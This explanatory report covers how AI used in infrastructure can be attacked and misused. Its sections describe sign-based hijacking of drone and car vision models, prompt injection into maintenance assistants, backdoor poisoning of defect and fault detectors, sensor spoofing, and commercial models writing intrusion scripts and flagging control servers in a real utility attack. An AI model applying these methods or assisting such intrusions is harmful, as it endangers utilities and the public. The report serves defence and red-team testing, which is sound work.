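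The model had three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on an empty roof, and the attacker put a sign on a crowded one. In the second, a drone searched for a particular police car, and the attacker labelled an ordinary car as police. The third used DriveLM, a research driving system that answers questions about street photographs before choosing an action. The attacker used a sign to urge the car to make an unsafe move, such as driving on while people were crossing.

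UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* also describes how the researchers printed signs for a small robot car and ran the car in the corridors of a university building. A second robot blocked the way, so the right command was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, it uses pictures the program had not practised on.

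| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone search | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving photographs | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, was reliable when there was no sign, but signs easily redirected it. InternVL, a smaller model with open weights, followed the signs less often but made more mistakes without them. On the driving photographs, the sign raised InternVL's rate of wrong answers by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o did worse under attack because it is better at reading.

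They also ran the landing task as a continuous flight in a simulator. Without a sign the drone always chose the safe roof, and with one it went to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs. (UC Santa Cruz gives 68.1% for drone landing, while the revised paper gives 72.8% for the pictures on which the program practised.)

A sign's wording mattered more than its colours, but both helped. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words worked 6% of the time even in the best colours. Well-chosen words worked 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in the best ones. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so people nearby might not understand an instruction that the model follows.

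GPT-4o's written explanations are the most worrying part of the results. In the robot car test, one explanation mentioned that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe to proceed. The model had identified the danger, so better obstacle recognition alone would not have prevented the error.

All of these were research systems, not commercial robotaxis. The robot car figures count the model's responses to photographs, not collisions on a road, and both models are now well behind the newest ones. A commercial vehicle may also have other sensors and fixed rules between such a model and the brakes, which the study didn't evaluate.

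A developer could make the model ignore all text, but then it would also ignore a road worker's handwritten warning. Accepting only authenticated instructions works in a private home, where the set of people is known, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the surroundings and the task. They leave testing defences to future work.

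One sensible fix, like the low-water switch in the pump example, is a separate distance sensor that stops the vehicle when something is in the way, regardless of the language model's output. A red team can test this by putting up signs that contradict the scene, in several languages and in good and bad light, and checking whether the vehicle moves. But a distance sensor can't distinguish a police car from an ordinary one, so for the search task the drone would need another way to identify its target, such as a radio tag.

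### False signals to lidar and satellite receivers

Lidar measures distance with laser light. It sends out a pulse, waits for the reflection and calculates the distance as

distance = speed of light × waiting time ÷ 2

Spoofing a sensor means sending it false signals so that it reports objects that aren't there or misses ones that are. A lidar measures distance by timing how long its light pulses take to return, and a reflection that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object about 30 metres away. If another light source produces a convincing pulse after 100 billionths of a second, the lidar records an object at about 15 metres. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) includes lidar perception among the parts of automated driving that attackers can target.

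Satellite navigation also depends on timing. A receiver works out its position from differences in the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a stronger transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming, or imitate them so that the receiver calculates a false position or time, which is called spoofing. A receiver can usually detect jamming because the signal disappears, but successful spoofing produces a result that looks normal. Some power and telephone networks use satellite signals to synchronize their clocks, so these attacks can affect more than vehicles.

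Interference of this kind already happens outside laboratories. UNN's *Russia has intensified hybrid attacks on European infrastructure since 2022* (2025), which draws on a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, lists GPS interference among the methods of the Russian special services, along with arson and damage to undersea cables. It counts 33 incidents in 2024, four times as many as in 2023, but doesn't give a separate figure for those involving GPS.

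The main defence against both kinds of spoofing is to compare sensors that work on different principles. If the lidar detects a wall 15 metres ahead but neither the camera nor the radar does, the lidar reading is suspect. If the satellite position jumps 300 metres in a second but the wheels have turned only far enough to cover 20, the satellite position is wrong. A slow drift in the reported position is much harder to catch. An error that grows by half a metre a second looks like ordinary inaccuracy at first, but reaches 30 metres after a minute. The vehicle's motion sensors also accumulate errors, so they can't correct the position indefinitely.

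When sensors disagree, the software must also decide which to rely on. If a car ignores every object that only one sensor detects, it may miss a real one, but if it brakes for every such object, an attacker can easily stop it. Coordinated false signals can fool several sensors at once, as in the Plymouth tests, so a red team should attack sensors in combination as well as one at a time. It can feed false satellite signals to the receiver through a cable or in a shielded room, where they won't affect other people's navigation. If an attacker drowns out the satellite signals completely, software can detect the loss but can't restore them, so a ship or a power network needs another way to find its position or keep time, such as radar and charts or an accurate local clock.

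### Damage to vehicles and data centres

An attacker can disable a vehicle's sensors without knowing how they work, for instance by painting over a camera or smashing a lidar. A red team can cover or disconnect each sensor in turn and check that the vehicle detects the loss and stops safely. Spare sensors with overlapping views help the vehicle keep going after minor damage. Some attackers, however, want the vehicle to stop, for instance so that it blocks a road. In that case the operator needs staff who can reach it quickly and tow it away.

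An AI system can also fail because of an attack on the distant data centre where it runs. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The outages affected banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Nearly 60 AWS services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* covers reports of a further strike in Bahrain around the start of April, on which Amazon did not immediately comment.

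In September, Russia attacked a series of data centres in Kyiv. RTVI's Russian-language account *«Скорбная Data»* lists strikes on several days in the second half of the month. The strikes took television channels off the air, and after those of 23 September about 100,000 households in the city had connection problems. One company, Cosmonova, said its data centre would not reopen.

According to Mint's *Decoded*, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in October, and later hit one that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. The largest of the Yandex sites, in Kaluga, has a capacity of 63 megawatts and more than 3,800 server racks. Yandex said several of its modules were completely out of service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

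Most of these buildings provided general computing, and the reports describe lost email, payments and broadcasts rather than accidents caused by an AI model becoming unavailable. The Yandex attacks were the most directly related to AI. Mint reports that the sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 processors, which Russia would find hard to replace because of restrictions on advanced chips.

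Copies elsewhere helped these operators, while better models would not have. An attack on 23 September destroyed the hosting company MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv, but only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian version of an article for Scientific American).

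In a September statement quoted by Mint, AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. But AWS could not restore data that existed only at two of the damaged sites. A customer who had kept one copy at each of those two would have lost both, so the distance between copies matters as well as their number. TechTarget adds that backup sites may share cables and network gateways.

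Physical protection can reduce the damage. Stokel-Walker reports that operators can put screens around generators and ventilation units, hang nets to obstruct reconnaissance from the air, and combine radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect drones. Generators and cooling equipment need protection because a data centre can't run without them, even if every server survives. But even when companies detect a drone, aviation law generally forbids them to jam it or shoot it down without official permission. Some newer drones also don't send radio control signals at all.

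A red team can simulate losing a site to a missile strike by switching the site off. It can then time how long the operator takes to restore the service from a distant copy, and check that the copy contains the current model and its settings as well as the data. For a water utility or a hospital, the more important test is to cut the link to the data centre without warning and find out whether staff can keep working by the old rules until the link is restored.

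## How can AI in infrastructure be attacked through its data, software and connections?

Attackers can reach an AI system in a plant through the text it processes, its training data, the components from its supplier, or its network connection. They can often do this from another country, although the main experiment on poisoned data also needed an object on a metal plate.

### Planted text in logs and work orders

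Engineers have begun trying out language models that turn sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. An attacker only has to get text into what such an assistant reads, perhaps through a contractor's account or a supplier's manual. Current language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail. The review treats this as an architectural problem that better standing instructions can't fix.

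Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) planted malicious instructions in the source documents or at the end of the prompt for six industrial paperwork tasks, including maintenance work orders. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, they report that the attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials on five models, and in 64% of the maintenance trials.

The aim of an attack mattered more than the task. In maintenance, attacks that replaced a true fact with a false one worked 97% of the time, while those that tried to make the model leave something out worked 27% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest this is because a false fact looks like an ordinary correction, which users often request. The choice of model mattered even more. Attacks succeeded in 84–90% of trials against three small open-weight models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives its version as both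 4.6 and 5). But even the Claude model accepted false facts 45% of the time. The researchers used made-up documents and searched the results for telltale phrases, so they measured how often planted content reached the finished document, not whether an engineer would have believed it.

A public contest produced much lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include participants' failed first guesses, and a real attacker can also try again.

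By the formula for fake road signs, an attack that works 0.5% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. Successes in the contest kept accumulating at a steady rate. But the contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. An outsider attacking a water company would usually have to find out which action to trigger first.

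Defences have had their best results in network operations, where an AI assistant reads tickets and logs and can change a network's settings. In *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), three small models with no defence chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. Safety reminders and labels on untrusted text cut this to 18–26%, and a second check by a language model cut it to 10%. Blocking every configuration change cut it to 5%, but also blocked all the changes that managers had genuinely approved.

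The most effective defence was ordinary software that checked each risky change against a separate approval record before the change could run. It checked the device, the exact change and the permitted time. It blocked all 240 attacks and allowed every approved change, although with 240 trials the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as 1.6%. The defence works only if the attacker can't edit the approval record.

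*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures harm to the physical process in a simulated nuclear control room operated by five AI agents. The attacker sent up to ten messages per session, posing, for example, as a manager, an outside body requesting work or a supplier with a safety notice. When the researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, the plant lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions. A third of the attacks succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. The simulator is simplified and text-based, so these figures can't be applied to a real reactor.

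Guardrails gave limited protection. In a separate experiment with fresh attacks for each model, ten guardrails together cut the rate from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, which could be due to chance. A plant that switches models therefore has to test its guardrails again.

A safety check can also fail because it reads the same false information as the agent. If an attacker has falsified a temperature reading that both use, they will agree on the wrong answer. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents for power distribution, points out that earlier tests, including *NRT-Bench*, never corrupted the evidence that the agent and the safety check shared.

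### From a planted note to a failed pump

Suppose the invented water utility uses an assistant to draft its work orders, and a bearing in pump 3 has begun to run hot. An attacker uses a contractor's stolen password to write in the maintenance log that a technician replaced the bearing last week and that the temperature sensor reads too high. The assistant treats the entry as true and drafts an order to postpone the inspection by three months. A planner finds the reason plausible and approves the order, and the bearing seizes five weeks later.

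| Step | Limited permissions | One-way data transfer | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false note enters the log | Stop it if contractors can write only about their own jobs | No effect | Stops it if a supervisor confirms every reported repair |
| The assistant drafts the order | No effect, because drafting is its job | No effect | No effect yet |
| The order takes effect | Prevent the assistant from issuing it alone | No effect, because the order goes to the maintenance office | Stops it if the planner checks other evidence |
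| In a worse version, the assistant also raises the pump's alarm limit | Stop it if the assistant can only read plant data | Stops it, because no command can travel back | Stops it if an engineer must approve every new limit |

One-way transfer is often the strongest protection for the controls, but it doesn't help with the wrong work order here, which affects the pump by leading a person not to inspect it. Human approval is the last chance to prevent the failure, and it works only if the planner checks something that didn't pass through the assistant, such as the stockroom's record that nobody took a bearing off the shelf. Watson and colleagues likewise recommend comparing several sources before a document goes any further.

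A red team can test this by adding false notes to a copy of the maintenance system and having real planners handle the resulting orders. The team should count the inspections postponed because of the false notes. If 45 of 100 false notes change the draft but the planners catch 43 of those, only two get through, and the utility's problem is far smaller than it would be without the planners' checks. CISA and ASD's ACSC go further and advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

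### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison a model that inspects equipment by changing the records it is trained on, or their labels. The worst result is usually a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as the Plymouth team's coloured marker.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such damage. If dangerous defects make up 1% of the test records, a model that misses all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. Reporting results separately for each type of defect solves that problem, but won't reveal a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the test data.

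*SHM*, a June 2026 statement from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a backdoor in a structural health monitoring system. Such systems use sensors to find defects in rails, bridges and industrial equipment. The institute calls its work the first experimental demonstration in which the trigger comes from the physical world. *Deceiving Defect Detection*, the team's slides from a September 2025 workshop, gives most of the detail.

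The researchers used a metal plate with a ring of piezoelectric sensors, which convert vibrations into electrical signals. A defect disturbs waves travelling through the plate. A neural network estimated the defect's position and radius from an image based on the signals. The network was trained on 1,810 simulated examples and 272 measured ones. The attack aimed to make it output a radius below 1 mm, small enough that the surface would need no repair.

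The team planted the backdoor by adding altered copies of the training examples. Each copy contained the trigger and gave the defect's radius as zero. The trigger was either a pattern in the image or a real object on the plate.

| Trigger | Success in the 2025 slides | Success in the 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the image | 85.7% to 98.2% | Over 90% |
| Object on the plate | 51.8% | Over 80% |

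The object was harder to use because it also disturbs the waves. In the 2025 tests it made every defect look smaller, but only about half of them fell below 1 mm, and the attack failed when the object and the defect hid each other from the sensors. CEA-List has not published the number of trials behind the newer figure, and in June the team was still preparing a full paper. Even without an attack, the network's radius estimates were off by 1.51 mm on average, which is more than the 1 mm threshold. The network may therefore miss some real defects when it is not under attack, and the success rates would be easier to interpret alongside that baseline rate.

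CEA-List describes the poisoned network's behaviour on normal data as unchanged, but the 2025 slides show the average radius error rising to as much as 2.06 mm, over a third more than before. An owner with a clean version for comparison might notice the increase. If a railway's owner missed it, a cracked rail could stay in service because the monitoring system classed the crack as harmless.

*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports a similar result on a simulated power distribution grid. The poisoned model classified voltage faults as normal when the trigger was present, and its accuracy on clean data was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unpoisoned model. The attack worked when 10% of the training data carried the trigger, which is a lot of data to corrupt. The attacker also needs control of some grid devices later to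 add the trigger to live readings.

Testers can look for a backdoor by running a program that searches for a small pattern which pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer. The CEA-List team adapted one such program, Neural Cleanse, and found the digital trigger relatively easy to detect, though only under strong assumptions. To look for a physical trigger, a red team could put various objects on a plate with a defect of known size and check whether any of them reduces the measured size.

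Careful record-keeping makes poisoning harder. *Wrong-Physics Backdoors in Neural PDE Operators* (2026) studies models that imitate physics simulations. Its attack replaces the correct answer with one that would be right under different physical conditions, so a poisoned record may look reasonable. The paper proposes cryptographically linking each record to the sample and conditions it came from, which should expose the swap. But the link can't help if the attacker creates the records. In either case, a railway can limit the damage by having inspectors regularly check some of the "harmless" readings with a different instrument.

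### Compromised models and vendor components

According to the CEA-List slides, the experiment used as many poisoned examples as clean ones, and the team also adjusted how the network learned from them. An intruder who can alter only a few records couldn't do that. The experiment therefore applies to an attacker who controls the training, which at many plants means the supplier or somebody who has broken into the supplier's systems.

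An attacker can also use this route to disable a plant's own defences. Some industrial sites use AI to detect intruders from odd patterns in the readings, and a vendor may train that detector on the plant's data. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in such detectors in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. Their best version hid attacks perfectly in some tests, and on average it reduced the detector's accuracy by 0.39, to 0.19. That implies an accuracy of only about 0.58 without the trigger, so the detector was already missing a good deal. With the backdoor, an intruder could change how a process runs while the security screen showed nothing unusual.

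Attackers often don't need to touch the model. In IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, 13% of organisations reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, according to Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*. These breaches most often came through compromised applications, plug-ins or the interfaces that connect programs, and 97% of the affected organisations lacked proper AI access controls. The breaches were in business systems, so the figures don't show how common such breaches are in operational technology (OT).

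CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators ask each vendor for a software bill of materials, a list of the product's components, and for details of where its AI models run. The contract should also require the vendor to tell customers if it learns that the AI can give improper advice, and the operator should be able to turn AI features off. The list helps an operator quickly check whether it has a plug-in with a known security hole, but it can't reveal a backdoor in a model, because a poisoned model has the same name and much the same file size as a clean one.

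Testers therefore need to examine the product itself. They can check that the installed model is the same file they tested, look for known security flaws in the software around it and, after each update, run the old and new versions on the same inputs. If the readings differ for one type of fault, the vendor should explain why. If it can't, the utility can go back to the old version if it kept a copy.

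### The AI's connection as a way into the plant

Many plants try to keep their control networks separate from the internet. But an AI service in the cloud needs a connection to the plant to get its data. An intruder who takes over the service may be able to use that connection to reach the control network, even if the AI model makes no mistakes.

Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Among AI systems already in operation at industrial sites, 26% could send data or commands back to the control systems, mostly through the cloud. Respondents weren't sure about another 26%, because the AI company, the cloud host and the maker of the control equipment each know their own part, but none of them documents what the combined system can do.

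An intruder with this access could change a setpoint, the target value for something like temperature or pressure. Setting it too high can damage equipment, and even a change to a safe value can shut a plant down if it happens too quickly for the process to adjust.

The strongest fix is a push-based design, in which the plant sends out the data the AI needs and accepts no incoming connections. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer this design, with one-way transfer where data has to reach business networks. A plant can also divide its network into zones and permit only listed connections between them, as the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards require. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that a company that follows these standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". That seems right for unauthorised connections but too optimistic in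 general, because a false work order travels over a permitted connection.

Some companies want the AI to adjust the process, which one-way transfer would prevent. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends that they put checks between the AI and the controller. Suppose a pipe can withstand 8 bar, the pressure is normally 4 to 5 bar, and the utility allows changes of at most 0.5 bar an hour. The checks would reject a setpoint of 9 bar, slow down a sudden jump from 4 to 5, and flag a request for 6. Hoffman also wants a person to approve any change that affects safety. An attacker could still hold the pressure at 4 bar on an evening when the town needs 5. That value passes every automatic check, but an independent pressure alarm would detect the shortfall.

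A red team should begin by tracing every connection the AI system has, including those the vendor set up for remote support. It can then log in with the AI's account and try to change a setting on a test controller, which would give the 26% who weren't sure an answer.

### Why a penetration test and a model test need each other

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a computer system through weak passwords, unpatched software or careless permissions. The test can find a forgotten remote connection, but it won't normally reveal a backdoor that makes a fully patched inspection model miss cracks when a certain object is nearby. Testing the model itself can reveal that backdoor, though not a stolen password that lets an intruder bypass the model.

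Attacks that combine both kinds of weakness are easy to miss even when a company pays for both tests. At the invented utility, penetration testers find that a former contractor's account can still add notes to the maintenance log. They rate this as low risk because the account can't run commands. A month later, the model testers find that the assistant accepts 45 of 100 false notes, which they rate as medium risk because they assume that only staff can write in the log. Neither team reports that a former contractor could use a false note to get a pump inspection postponed.

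Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are safe on their own can be vulnerable in combination, and they want cyber and AI specialists on the same team. The utility could give such a team a goal in the physical process, such as getting the inspection of pump 3 postponed, and let it use any route within agreed limits. Cyber specialists would contribute those limits, known as rules of engagement, and their experience in imitating real intruders. AI specialists would know to repeat each attack many times, since a language model may refuse an instruction once and follow it on the next attempt. Some of this work can be done away from a live plant, since the US Department of Energy has released a testbed for evaluating AI agents in OT, according to *Agreement Is Not Assurance*.

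A joint test also makes it easier to choose a fix. Nobody knows how to make a language model reliably reject false notes, but an administrator can close the contractor's account in a few minutes. The utility should do that first. It should then require a supervisor to confirm each reported repair, because another password will eventually leak.

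## How does AI help people who attack infrastructure?

In the cases made public so far, AI has mostly saved attackers time. They have used commercial models to pick out targets, write software and guess passwords. To damage a physical process, an attacker also has to know what change would damage it, and there is much less evidence that AI can supply that knowledge.

### Why access is not enough

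Cyberattacks with physical effects are rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security company, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Access isn't the main obstacle to these attacks. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe has links to Iran has been connecting to industrial controllers that their owners left open to the internet, without needing a software flaw.

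Suppose an intruder gets into the invented water utility and stops every pump. The 2,400 cubic metres of water above the fire reserve would last almost six hours at average demand, so an operator could prevent any harm by restarting the pumps within that time. To do lasting damage, the intruder would have to understand how that tank works with its pumps and alarms, and much of this isn't in any published manual.

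Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes two attacks on Israeli targets that show the difference it makes when attackers understand the equipment. At a food producer, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a coding error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to operate the equipment. The security company Kaspersky, which reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, called many modern attempts "either timid, lazy, or clumsy".

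The sabotage program fast16, which has core components from 2005, is at the other extreme. It altered the results of engineering simulations, including some of high explosives, without alerting the engineers. Its developers must have known a lot about nuclear weapon design.

Attackers also have reasons other than lack of knowledge to hold back. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that criminal groups want money and that hurting people is bad for business, while governments have to expect retaliation. Some disruption takes less skill than wrecking a compressor. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that over about six months in 2026, attackers caused pressure loss and flooding at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed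 any of these incidents to AI.

### The intrusion in Monterrey

The best-documented case of AI in a real attack on a utility comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility of the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the intrusion at the utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

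According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the victims' networks and kept improving it as parts failed. It relied on publicly known techniques. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of software development to hours.

The attacker had shown no earlier interest in control systems. While mapping the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the plant's equipment, identified it as important and recommended it as a target. Claude then researched the product and ran a large automated attempt to guess the password, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems.

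By pointing out the server, Claude told the Monterrey attacker where the plant's controls were. That was useful, but the intruder at the Israeli food producer also knew what to do after reaching the controls there. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in arguing that Claude supplied the knowledge whose scarcity has kept sabotage rare. The Monterrey attack ended at a login page, so it doesn't show whether Claude could have worked out how to damage a water system.

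In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of attackers who use AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in factories, power systems and water systems. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) says that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. The agencies think the attackers are probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. Attackers need less expertise in the controllers themselves, but they still have to find out what each controller does in a given plant, although stolen documents can help. TechTarget reports that Dragos has seen several groups copy configuration files and alarm data and study how plants regulate their processes. A language model could help such a group read what it has stolen.

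### What three companies tested

Booz Allen Hamilton, Frenos and Forescout have each tested how well AI can attack industrial systems. Like Dragos, all three sell security services and benefit when plant owners worry, so the conditions of their tests deserve more attention than the headlines. (Some of what these companies publish is reassuring, though. Dragos wrote that it had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.)

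In October 2026, Frenos reported tests of how well ten AI models, which it did not name, could plan attacks. The models made 13,884 separate decisions, produced 2,520 complete attack plans and carried out 576 runs in a simulator, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The table uses figures from Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* to show the share of planning attempts that succeeded. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run.

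| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos told each model about the target, the access it already had, the actions available and the goal. The models had to put the steps in a workable order. This takes skill, but a list of available actions already contains some of the engineering knowledge that attackers usually lack. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the model didn't have.

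The weaker models may be more useful than one would expect from their scores, because an attacker can ask more than once. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 31.9% of the time would produce at least one working plan in five tries 85% of the time. The attacker would then have to tell which plans would work. Frenos could check them in a simulator, but an attacker without a simulator of the plant would need an engineer's judgement.

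In 2026, Forescout tested Claude on a real controller. Its researchers already had a program that took over one model of controller, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of expert help from the researchers, who led it out of dead ends and explained parts of the controller's software. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in fees. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

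When the researchers then tried to extend the attack, Claude permanently disabled the controller. That would be a failure for a spy, because a disabled controller is easy to notice, but it might be acceptable to a saboteur.

This result may soon be out of date. Forescout used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, for the hardest part. In mid-2025, 55% of the 50 models Forescout tested failed at basic searches for software flaws, but every model did well in a 2026 follow-up, according to ITPro's *AI is now a 'standard part of the attacker toolkit'*.

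Booz Allen's test, published on 6 October 2026, came closest to a complete attack. The company built an isolated mock factory in its Virginia laboratory, with real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It told the AI models which parts of the network were in scope but gave them no engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer defences to acting in the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

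People had to approve each of the models' exploits and physical actions beforehand, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), which describes the findings as preliminary. An attacker could run a model without these pauses, but then nobody would be there to catch a mistake like the one that ruined Forescout's controller.

Booz Allen's models did show some understanding of equipment. One identified a protective relay, a device that cuts power when it detects a fault, as critical to safety. The model that moved the arm first worked out its limits of motion. Another found that it could send commands to controllers while showing operators false readings. But Booz Allen had chosen the objectives, and moving an arm within its limits falls far short of knowing which change would ruin a batch of chemicals or burst a water main, which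 none of the three tests measured directly.

### Government tests of general models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests general-purpose models for hacking ability. At the start of December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time but took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

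AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Zero Energy is an office and research network with no industrial equipment, so the test covers moving through an organisation's computers, the stage at which the Monterrey attacker succeeded.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two exercises, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power a model could use during an attack improved its performance by a similar amount, and AISI saw no levelling off. A test that allows little computing power can therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker would achieve.

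Added software can matter as much as budget. Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they broke into an office network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. When the company gave it additional attack software, it closed the gap with the leading models, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk.

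### What developers can change

Red teaming can help in two ways. Developers and governments can test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and the June 2026 executive order concerns this kind of early access. Infrastructure operators can also use AI to attack their own defences.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides the developers' work into assessing what a model can do, adding protections against misuse, and testing those protections. AISI's Zero Energy tests did the first of these. The safeguards were switched off, so the results don't measure how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to get the same help. A developer that finds a dangerous ability can train the model to refuse related requests, watch for suspicious accounts, limit who gets access or delay the release.

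Developers would also need to know how much a model adds to what a person could do alone, which researchers call uplift. Uplift depends on the person. Forescout's expert may have gained nothing, while the Monterrey attacker, who showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, received guidance on them. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators require developers to report uplift.

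The Monterrey attack also shows the limits of safeguards. Claude was a commercial product with protections against misuse, but the attacker still got months of work out of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts involved but pointed out that legitimate security teams use models to analyse large amounts of data in the same way. A model that refused all such work would be of little use to defenders.

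### What operators can change

An operator can change its own passwords, network connections and equipment settings, though it can't retrain Claude. In Monterrey, a password that resisted guessing stopped the attack at the edge of the control systems. In one run in Booz Allen's laboratory, a local setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely. Firewalls and network divisions also slowed the models down, though the models often found another way. An operator can use AI to look for those other ways before an attacker does.

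Anthropic ran a simulated attack of this kind in summer 2025 as part of its work on infrastructure security. When a tool the researchers had supplied failed, Claude Sonnet 4 found a different method. A tester with a fixed list of attacks might have recorded the failure and moved on, leaving the operator overconfident in its defences.

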